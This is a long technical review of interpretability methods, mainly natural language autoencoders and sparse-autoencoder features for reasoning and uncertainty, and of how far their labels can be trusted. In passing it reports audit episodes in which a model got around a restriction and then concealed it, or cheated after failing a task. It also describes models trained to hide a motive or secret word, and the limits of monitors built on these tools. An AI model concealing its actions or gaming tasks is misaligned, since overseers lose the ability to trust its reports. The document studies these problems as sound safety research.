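A high FVE shows that the text contains information that distinguishes h from other vectors, at least for this reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a text can do this without describing h correctly. Similarly, a code name can identify a person to someone who has the list of names, even if it doesn't describe that person.

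Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "guilt" and "deletion" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading the text. Every reconstruction would be just as accurate, but a person reading the text would be misled. Therefore, no reconstruction score can guarantee that a human reader will learn the truth.

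Such a private code does not seem to be the main problem in practice. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. Invented details are much more common. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes checkable claims about the text it has supposedly just read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that 64% of the NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details.

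Results for open models are worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of their claims. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA given the model's activity produced "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Some unsupported claims may still be true of the model. The line about the carrot doesn't mention a rabbit, so this check would count "rabbit" as unsupported even if the model was planning to write it. This explanation doesn't apply to claims that the text contradicts.

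More training doesn't reliably reduce false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's NLA for a small Qwen model, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

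Zhang and Turner also trained a second NLA that started from deliberately false summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. A few true words may account for most of this score. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each summary reached 0.67. Another possibility is that the false claims vary with the text in a way that the reconstructor can decode.

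The explanations are still informative. When Lek and colleagues gave a language model only an explanation and ten possible continuations of the text, it picked the real one 97–99% of the time. Denamganaï found limits to this by scoring monitors on a scale where 0% is their performance with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect. On one model, monitors that used the NLA scored 58–74% at recognising which conversation a description belonged to. They did much worse at choosing between a true description and versions with one or two false claims. On that task, a language-model judge scored 12% when it read the explanations for one model and about 25% for another, but 92–100% when it read the transcripts.

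Anthropic's advice fits these results. Its researchers read explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because recurring claims about the text are more often true. In the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic treated consistent mention of a concept as "solid evidence" that the model's activity represents it. Such evidence supports a content label. If a verbalizer repeatedly mentions guilt, the concept of guilt is probably present, but the model could be representing its own guilt, a user's accusation or a character's remorse.

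### When agreement counts as evidence

Supporters of the fourth view can accept that each tool is unreliable and still argue that several together are convincing. This argument depends on the tools erring independently. Suppose they do, that a label has a 20% chance of being right, and that each tool supports it 80% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. Support from one tool raises the chance that the label is right to 50%, support from a second raises it to 80%, and support from a third raises it to 94%.

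Now suppose that the second tool tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. When the first tool has supported the label, the second also supports it 90% of the time if the label is right and 70% of the time if it is wrong. The second tool's support then raises the chance that the label is right only from 50% to 56%. If the second tool always gives the same result as the first, it adds no evidence.

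The tools in the Mythos Preview audit have a lot in common:

| Tool | What it reads | Where its words come from |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | The model's activity at a middle layer | Contrasting texts from an automated system, and passages that activate the feature |
| Emotion directions | The model's activity | Stories about each emotion, which Claude wrote in the original study |
| Activation verbalizer | The model's activity at one token | A style learned from Claude's summaries, plus the verbalizer's own knowledge |
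| Sorting of flagged transcripts | The transcripts | Claude's judgement of why the feature was active |

The first three tools read activity from the same model, so all of them can respond to the same misleading cue in a transcript. If the contrasting texts and the stories for "guilt" all involve broken rules, the feature and the emotion direction may both track broken rules rather than guilt. Where Claude writes the texts, the names or the judgements, its idea of what guilt looks like affects more than one tool.

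A verbalizer can also add its own inferences. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that verbalizers' descriptions often reflect the verbalizer's knowledge of the world more than the target model's. A verbalizer that reads "files emptied without permission" from the activity could add guilt to its description because people in such situations often feel guilty. Seeing guilt in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens doesn't rule this out, since the same verbalizer may draw the same inference at each token.

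Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and SAE features, even though many specific claims in the explanations were false. The agreement is on broad themes, because SAE features are usually less specific than the claims. A feature that only indicates that something in the context concerns deception can't confirm a claim such as "the model is trying to mislead its grader".

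Several experiments with one tool can share a flaw too. To test whether NLAs detect evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, steered the model and made test prompts more realistic. The NLA's readings changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld object that a feature of the prompts, such as their artificial style, could produce the same changes even if the model had no belief about being tested.

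### Looking for disagreement

In April 2026, Peiris proposed taking emotion readings during the episodes of concealment, which would show whether the tools disagree. Anthropic's system card has the opposite gap for episodes in which the model failed at a task and then cheated, because it gives only emotion-direction readings for those. Anthropic reported emotion directions, SAE features and verbalizer explanations together only for destructive actions.

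In one concealment episode, the verbalizer described "escalating excitement" while the model worked out how to get around a restriction. Once the model began to hide what it had done, the descriptions became purely strategic. Peiris predicts that emotion readings will persist through both phases if functional emotions drive the behaviour. If the emotion directions only reflect part of the situation, their readings should go flat during concealment.

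For the cheating episodes, Peiris would check whether SAE features related to cheating become active before or together with the "desperate" direction. If they do, desperation is more likely to be a by-product of the situation than the cause of the cheating. The order alone wouldn't settle this, since an early feature might only mark that cheating was possible.

Disagreement between the two tools in these tests would be more informative than agreement, because their readings could rise and fall together if both were responding to the same words in the transcript.

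### Evidence from outside the activity

Agreement is most convincing when the second piece of evidence doesn't come from the model's activity. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the other language well before the model wrote in it, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, which an error in the verbalizer could hardly have caused.

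Researchers can also plant a fact in a model and see whether a tool finds it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. NLAs recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activity differed from the original model's.

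NLAs do worse at identifying why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary use and tested its causes by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

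Another model then had to predict from the transcript whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Giving it SAE labels, NLA explanations or a tool that answers questions about the model's activity did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA explanations explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

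Explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) may lack some information because it isn't in the model's activity. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, suggest this as one explanation for their results on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. The NLAs stopped getting better at showing whether a hint had caused a wrong answer after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the method didn't help. But in Denamganaï's similar test on two other models, a simple probe could tell from the activity whether a hint had caused the answer. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, so the verbalizer left out information that was available in those models.

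## Do "reasoning" features follow reasoning or its vocabulary?

Words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" are far more common in a language model's written-out reasoning than in ordinary prose. Researchers have found hundreds of features that are more active on such reasoning than on other text. Before labeling any of them "reasoning", they have to test whether it responds to the reasoning itself or only to the words that tend to accompany it.

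### Starting from ten words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, argue that some features are correctly labeled "reasoning". They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. They hypothesized that the words people use when they think aloud also mark when the model reasons. To find those words, they compared traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems. They ranked words by how much more often they appeared in the traces than in the solutions, dropped words that are common in books, and picked ten that suggested reasoning.

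They then scored all 65,536 features of an SAE. Let s(near) be a feature's share of all feature activity close to the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it, and let s(far) be its share everywhere else. The score is

ReasonScore = s(near) × H^0.7 − s(far)

where H measures how evenly the feature's activity spreads over the ten words. H is 0 if the feature is active around only one of them and 1 if it is equally active around all ten. Suppose a feature has 1% of the activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active around all ten words, it scores 0.010 − 0.001 = 0.009. If it is equally active around two and inactive around the rest, H is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.003. A feature for "wait" alone scores −0.001.

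The formula filters out features that respond to a single word, but a feature that responds to hesitant vocabulary in general would score very well. Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They also required a feature to affect the probabilities of tokens related to reasoning, so vocabulary influenced this step too.

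Next they steered the model while it solved problems by adding a feature's direction at twice the feature's maximum strength. The table shows results for three of the features. Accuracy is scored on the most common answer in four attempts.

| Feature | AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | MATH-500 (500 school-level problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Reasoning length on MATH-500 |
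|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 tokens |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 tokens |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 tokens |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 tokens |

Six features, including the first two in the table, raised accuracy on all three tests. The researchers had chosen most of these features because they raised accuracy on MATH-500 in a first round, so the later MATH-500 scores are probably somewhat too high. The largest gain was on AIME, where feature 61104 raised the number of correct problems from 16 to 20. This feature made the reasoning shorter on all three tests, so longer deliberation cannot explain its effect.

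A comparison with random features weakens this evidence further. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) steered the same model and found that randomly chosen features raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.6 points, while their best group raised it by 4.6. If steering with arbitrary features helps this much, an improvement is weak evidence that a feature is related to reasoning.

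Vocabulary is a weaker explanation for how the features emerged. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, which had not had the reasoning training, and found no close match for any of the 46 features. When they continued training the SAE on this model's activity while it read reasoning traces, matches appeared for only 4%. When they used both the traces and the reasoning model, matches appeared for 51–60%. A feature that only recognised "wait" should have appeared when the original model read traces full of that word. But a feature that helps the model to *write* "wait" would fit the results, because the original model had not learned to write in that style. Training may also have rotated some existing directions enough that they fell below the threshold for a match (a cosine similarity of 0.7).

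### Swapping features between prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried to show that such features causally affect a model's answers. They gave school-level word problems to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. One version of the prompt began with three worked examples, which encourage chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out the steps before the answer), and the other contained only the problem. The researchers selected the features whose strengths at the last token of the prompt differed most between the two runs. They then copied those strengths from the run with examples into the run without examples and measured how likely the model was to give the correct answer.

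The correct answer usually became more likely in the larger model, but in the smaller one the effect varied widely and was often harmful. However, randomly chosen features often helped the larger model more than the features with the biggest differences did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

The swap is limited evidence about reasoning because it took place before the model had written any. Worked examples also show the model what form an answer should take, and the copied features may have carried that information. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, and feature 12 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 12 in the other. The swap is therefore meaningful only if both runs went through the same SAE.

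The success of the random features is a reason to be cautious about contrastive selection. The features that differ most between two sets of inputs may not be the ones that matter, and they may reflect some other difference between the sets. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes two features selected by a contrast based on a reward signal. One was active on mathematical symbols, and the other on words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", but also on common function words. The paper does not claim that either feature causes reasoning.

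### Putting the words into other text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues directly test contrastive selection. They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text, including text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore", on which it must stay inactive. The feature must also stay active on paraphrases of the reasoning.

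They compared web text with two sets of reasoning traces, one on mathematics and one on general questions. For each text, they recorded the highest activity that a feature reached at any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning traces − average on web text) / standard deviation within the groups

If a feature averages 10 on the traces and 6 on web text, with a standard deviation of 5, then d is 0.8, which by convention is a large difference. The researchers took the top 100 features as candidates and repeated the procedure in 22 configurations, varying the model, layer, reasoning texts and ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated reasoning traces from web text.

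Ma and colleagues tested whether words alone could activate the candidate features. They listed the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few into web text. The simplest version added three tokens to a 64-token passage. They tried eight methods, some of which inserted short phrases, and classified each feature by the method that raised its activity most. Here d compares the same kind of web text with and without the insertions.

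| Class | Effect of the best method | Candidates per 100, main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8 | 23–66 |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55 |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates therefore responded at least weakly to the inserted words. Including the other eight configurations widens the range to 43–96%. In the one configuration where the researchers compared the methods, putting three tokens at the front of the passage worked best for 70% of the features, so most of them hardly needed a suitable context.

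A feature for revision could be classed as weakly token-driven, because "wait" is some evidence that a revision is coming and the feature might reasonably respond a little to the word. This explanation is less plausible for a feature with a d of 0.8. Features that responded that strongly were common in the Gemma 3 models but rare in Gemma 2 2B, where they made up only one or two of every 100 candidates.

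### Counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples to the context-dependent features. They gave Gemini the texts and tokens that most activated each feature. Gemini proposed what the feature was responding to and wrote two kinds of passage. The first kind contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a false positive if the feature reached more than half of its maximum activity on the reasoning traces. The second kind reworded reasoning that had activated the feature, and counted as a false negative if the feature's activity stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds, and Gemini then judged whether the feature was genuine.

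Feature 444 in Gemma 3 4B, for example, was highly active on traces that set out a plan, such as breaking the subtraction of mixed fractions into manageable steps. But it was also strongly active on a passage that begins "The editor circled the sentence in red" and then describes an awkward structure and an unclear topic. It was nearly inactive on a plainly worded explanation of how to subtract 27 from 100 by borrowing. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature responds to abstract nouns such as "process", "sentence" and "topic", which are common in plans.

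The researchers examined 248 context-dependent features from the main configurations in this way, and Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236. Another 126 examinations in the remaining configurations gave the same result. Many of the features responded to stock opening phrases. One was as active on "First, I need to wipe the table" as on arithmetic that also began with "First, I need to".

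Another of their findings does not rely on Gemini's judgement. If the candidates included features for reasoning in general, the same features should turn up whether the traces are about mathematics or other questions. In six Gemma 3 configurations, the 100 candidates from mathematics traces and the 100 from other traces had only 11 to 32 features in common.

### Why sparsity could favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the model's activity during reasoning has two parts. The first comes from a cue, such as the word "wait", and always has the same direction and size a. The second varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and is spread evenly over n further directions, with an average squared length of b².

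The best possible dictionary for the SAE has one feature for each of these directions, all at right angles. Because the directions don't overlap, the sparsity penalty, with coefficient λ, acts on each strength separately. It shrinks the strength by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. With λ = 0.5, a cue of size 1 shrinks by 0.25, to 0.75.

Let the varying part also have a total energy of 1. If it is spread over 16 directions, its typical size along each one is 1/√16 = 0.25, exactly the amount that the penalty removes. Over 100 directions the typical size is 0.1, and a strength has to be 2.5 times the typical size to survive at all. The theorem puts an upper limit on the energy that the SAE recovers from the varying part:

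recovered energy ≤ b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

| Directions (n) | u | Upper limit on recovered energy | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 0.0024 |

The cue keeps 0.75² = 0.56 of its energy in both cases. An SAE could therefore represent "wait" well and lose nearly everything else about the reasoning, even if its dictionary contained the right directions.

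The conclusion assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If every revision of an answer added the same direction to the model's activity, that direction would survive the penalty as easily as the word does. The theorem doesn't show whether real models have such a direction, and Ma and colleagues present it only as a motivation for their experiments. Their Gemma 3 SAEs also use a different penalty, on the number of active features, although it too penalizes many small strengths more than one large one.

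### How much the failed search shows

The selection method made it hard for some good features to become candidates. Besides a high d, a feature needed an AUROC of at least 0.6, so a random reasoning trace had to activate it more than a random web text in at least 60% of comparisons. If 5% of traces contained a revision, a feature that was active on exactly those traces and never on web text would have an AUROC of 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525 (counting ties as half), and the procedure would have discarded it. Revisions may well have been this rare, because the researchers cut every text to 64 tokens. In a long trace, that covers little more than the opening, where a model restates the problem and announces a plan, which would help explain why so many candidates responded to phrases like "First, I need to".

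The models in these tests were also reading text they had been given, not solving problems. A feature that met all three criteria would have justified the content label "this text contains reasoning". The tests could have missed a feature that contributes to reasoning only while the model works out its own answer.

The criteria also require a single feature that follows reasoning in general. People use the word "reasoning" for subtraction, for finding a fault in a car and for imagining what would have happened if a war had ended differently. A model might use different features for each of these, much as Hanna and Ameisen's models learned to plan task by task. A feature for borrowing in subtraction could regularly contribute to the model's arithmetic and still fail the criteria.

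Some of Gemini's counterexamples are less convincing than the one about the editor. In one that is supposed to contain no reasoning, a narrator decides to check the car's tyre pressure, looks up the recommended level and works out which tyre is low. Many people would call that practical reasoning, so a feature for making plans should be active on it. The rewordings have the opposite problem, because they can remove reasoning that was in the original. In one case, the original trace contains a plan for answering a question about context in AI systems, while the rewording only states that context helps such systems interpret ambiguous queries. The feature may have become inactive because the plan was gone.

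Even features with undisputed labels might fail a search of this kind. Ma and colleagues did not run it on features with concrete labels, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", so there is no baseline for the count of zero. As a rough comparison, the features with content labels in Karne's study missed 7.3% of reworded English sentences at layer 53. In the search, Gemini wrote five rewordings per round for up to ten rounds. If a feature missed each of 50 rewordings independently at Karne's rate, it would have about a 72% chance of missing at least three. Failing the test within ten rounds is therefore weak evidence against a label.

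How quickly the features failed is more informative. Ma and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the searches ended within two rounds, although they give the total there as 153 features, not 248. At Karne's rate, three misses in ten rewordings would happen only about 3% of the time. But the comparison is unfair because Gemini deliberately avoided the words that seemed to activate the feature, and Karne's rewordings did not. Running the same search on a hundred content features would provide a fair comparison.

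The steering results need a different reading from the one in the abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, which describes the changes as "minimal". Steering Gemma 3 12B with its top three features produced the following accuracies.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
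| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Steering feature 1053 cut accuracy on GPQA by almost two-thirds. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The drop doesn't show that the feature represents reasoning, since any strong disturbance might do the same. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) similarly reports that suppressing three prominent "reasoning" features severely damaged the model's ability to produce formal output, whatever role each feature seemed to have. The paper concludes that the model does not process reasoning and formatting independently, in which case a drop in accuracy could come from damage to either.

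Ma and colleagues tested the same model and SAE as Galichin and colleagues, and found that between 59% and 77% of their candidate features were at least weakly token-driven. But they chose those candidates by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore, so they did not specifically test the 46 features. The two sets of results are compatible in any case. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that such features can change a model's reasoning traces or strategies, and that tests with inserted cues and rewordings can still cast doubt on the label "abstract reasoning".

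### Looking beyond single tokens

Later researchers have responded to the study partly by confirming it and partly by changing what a feature describes. Lin and colleagues repeated the insertion test on the DeepSeek model and got almost the same classification, with 21 context-dependent features per 100 where Ma and colleagues had found 23. They then looked for a way to recognise such features without writing any test passages. Their measure starts from how much a small change to each earlier token would affect the feature's activity. If p(t) is the share of this influence that comes from token t, the feature's nonlocality is

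H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A feature that depends on a single token has a nonlocality of 0, and one that depends equally on 64 tokens has a nonlocality of 6. Lin and colleagues paired context-dependent reasoning features with token-driven ones, and the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality in 73–84% of pairs. This supports the distinction between the two classes, but high nonlocality does not show that a feature tracks reasoning, because a feature for the topic of mathematics would also depend on many tokens.

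In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem comes from training SAEs on single tokens, because an SAE that has to reconstruct the activity at every token will spend many of its features on wording and format. They averaged the activity of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE on the averages. They searched this SAE and two token-level SAEs for features that matched planning, backtracking and three other relations, fixed a threshold for each feature, and then tested the features on rewritten passages. Some of these passages expressed the relation without its usual words ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another"), while others used those words for something else ("Please wait by the entrance").

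The feature from the averaged SAE detected 66% of the passages that showed backtracking without the usual words, while the features from the token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. This is the best evidence so far that an SAE feature can follow something more abstract than the vocabulary of backtracking. The feature may still follow content, though. The model was reading about somebody who changes a plan, and the test doesn't show that the same feature is active when the model changes its own plan. Wang and colleagues could check this by having a model solve problems and comparing the feature's activity with changes in the answer the model would give.

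*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encodes solutions one step at a time. The encoder, a small language model, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and compresses the current step into a sparse list of numbers. A decoder then has to reconstruct the step from this list and the earlier text, so the list only needs to contain what the step adds.

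The researchers trained classifiers to predict from these numbers whether a step is correct and whether it follows logically from the steps before it. A useful baseline is to always predict the more common answer.

| Input to the classifier | Correct (GSM8K, school problems) | Correct (MATH-500) | Logical (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: always the more common answer | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% |
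| Token-level SAE, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| Step-level SAE based on Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| Step-level SAE based on Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% |

On GSM8K, the better step-level SAE made about a third fewer errors than the baseline. On MATH-500, it improved the prediction of logicality, but the token-level SAE was slightly better at predicting correctness.

Yang and colleagues' classifiers show that the text of a step contains signs of whether it is correct. They use features from a separately trained encoder that processes the finished step, so they don't show that the model that wrote the step had this information or used it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish what Yang and colleagues infer, that language models have at least partial information about a step's correctness while generating it. The classifiers also combine many features, with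 16–29% active on an average step, so the features together could contain information about correctness even if no single one deserves the label "correct step".

Ma and colleagues' results concern single features with a single meaning. They explicitly leave open the possibility that a model represents reasoning across many features or in features that mix it with cues. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) and *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) look for such structure without starting from a list of words. The first builds a taxonomy of reasoning mechanisms from the bottom up, because categories that people derive from reading traces are subjective and may miss patterns.

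*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* describes RISE, a method for finding reasoning behaviours among an SAE's feature directions. Strengthening or weakening some of these directions controlled reflection and backtracking. RISE also found a cluster of directions for confidence, a behaviour that is hard to define by particular words. Steering with these directions shifted the model's response style towards more confident answers, but they may be unrelated to how likely the answers are to be right. RISE avoids the bias that Galichin and colleagues introduced by starting from ten words, though someone still has to name the clusters afterwards.

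## What do "uncertainty" features measure?

Researchers use the word "uncertainty" for at least five things, and each can occur without most of the others.

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Spread of the next-token probabilities | Asked to name any fruit, a model gives similar probabilities to several fruits, all of them acceptable |
| Likelihood of being wrong | Asked for the capital of Australia, a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 |
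| Not recognising a name | A model has never seen the name "Wilson Brown" but only has to count the words in it |
| Difficulty of the question | A model answers an olympiad problem at once because its training data included the solution |
| Hedging words in the text | A model copies out the sentence "The cause of the fire remains unknown" |

The five tend to occur together. A hard question may mention obscure names, make the model spread its probability over many options, and lead to a wrong answer. A feature that researchers select for one meaning will therefore often be active for the others too.

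### Entropy

Researchers usually measure spread by entropy. If a model gives its options the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If a model answers a four-option question confidently, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.17. If every option has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39, the highest value possible with four options.

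The formula doesn't depend on which option is correct, so a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.97 also has an entropy of 0.17. Over many questions, though, low-entropy answers are more often right.

### Sorting answers by confidence and correctness

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the first two meanings. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, and used half to find features and half to test them. They labeled answers "confident" if their entropy was in the lowest quarter and "uncertain" if it was in the highest quarter, and left out the rest.

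| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

Groups A and C are both right but differ in confidence, while A and B are both confident but differ in correctness. The researchers left out group D and tested whether each SAE feature, at the last token of the prompt, was more active in C than in A, and whether it was more active in B than in A. They called features that passed only the first test "pure uncertainty" features, those that passed only the second "pure incorrectness" features, and those that passed both "confounded".

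| Features | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 |

They then removed up to five features per layer from each category, one at a time. Removing pure incorrectness features had almost no effect. In Llama, 68% of the 137 they tested left accuracy nearly unchanged, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points. Removing a single pure uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma, both in late layers. Of the 160 pure uncertainty features they tested in Llama, 63 lowered entropy without lowering accuracy when removed. Removing those 63 together reduced entropy by 0.38 and barely changed accuracy.

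Patel and colleagues applied the same screen to the confounded features, which left 55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma. They then removed these together on the second half of the questions. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen active features that had also passed the screen.

| Removed features | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
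| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Confounded | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The control shows that the fall in entropy is specific to the confounded features. Accuracy rose only slightly, by about 77 correct answers out of 7,000 in Llama and 14 in Gemma. Llama's gains were slightly smaller on two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and RACE, where the researchers reused the features they had chosen on MMLU.

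Patel and colleagues conclude that confounded features harm the model's output, but the entropy figures suggest that removing these features made Llama heavily overconfident. An average entropy of 0.205 is possible only if the model gives its first choices an average probability of at least 0.85, and Llama was right only 63% of the time. The conclusion also depends on how the features were screened. When the researchers selected confounded features only for lowering entropy, 86 qualified, and removing them cut Llama's accuracy by 10.8 points.

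### Testing the "pure" labels

A feature counts as "pure uncertainty" if it passes one test and fails the other. But it may fail the second test only because there are too few confident wrong answers to reveal a difference. Whether a feature counts as "pure" also depends partly on the entropy cutoff. When Patel and colleagues divided all the questions at the median entropy, which put more answers in every group, only 38.7% of the pure uncertainty features and 7.5% of the pure incorrectness features in Llama kept their classification, and the number of confounded features grew to 4.6 times its original size. In Gemma, 61.1% of the pure uncertainty features and 16.4% of the pure incorrectness features kept theirs.

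The researchers also tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Features that passed by chance would rarely pass both tests, so most would end up in a pure category, and removing them would do nothing. Chance could therefore explain some of the inert incorrectness features, but not most of them, because most became confounded at the looser cutoff, and chance findings should have dropped out instead.

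Difficulty is a more serious problem for the uncertainty label. Comparing A with C holds correctness fixed, but the questions in C are probably harder and may come from different subjects. If the model is less confident about law than about biology, a feature for legal vocabulary could pass the test. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their pure uncertainty features may encode difficulty or subject. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a difficulty probe still worked after controls for problem length and topic. In two of the models, first-token entropy added almost nothing to the probe. A model can therefore represent difficulty in a form that its entropy doesn't capture.

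The largest effects may follow from the definition of entropy. Some late-layer uncertainty features differed between groups A and C by more than six standard deviations, and the removal that did the most damage in Llama was at layer 31 of 32. At the last token of the prompt, the activity there turns almost directly into scores for the letters A, B, C and D, from which the entropy is calculated. If the scores are 4, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.53. A feature that subtracts 3 from the first score makes all four equal and raises the entropy to 1.39.

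A feature that evens out the answer scores would be more active on high-entropy answers because it raises their entropy. Removing it could also lower accuracy by changing which answer letter the model chooses. These results would support the label "evens out the answer scores", which describes an effect on the output, but they would not show that the model has assessed how much it knows.

This objection applies less to features in the middle of the network. In Llama, three confounded features at layer 18 predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.787 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.805 for the entropy of the finished answer. Accuracy rose from 62% to 81% when the model answered only the 53% of questions for which the three features predicted at least a 60% chance of success. These features carry useful information about likely errors, though that information could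 come from the difficulty or subject of the question.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied a narrower property. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They then looked for SAE features that separated the two groups at the last token of the name, across all four entity types. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

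Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Preventing the model from writing along that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

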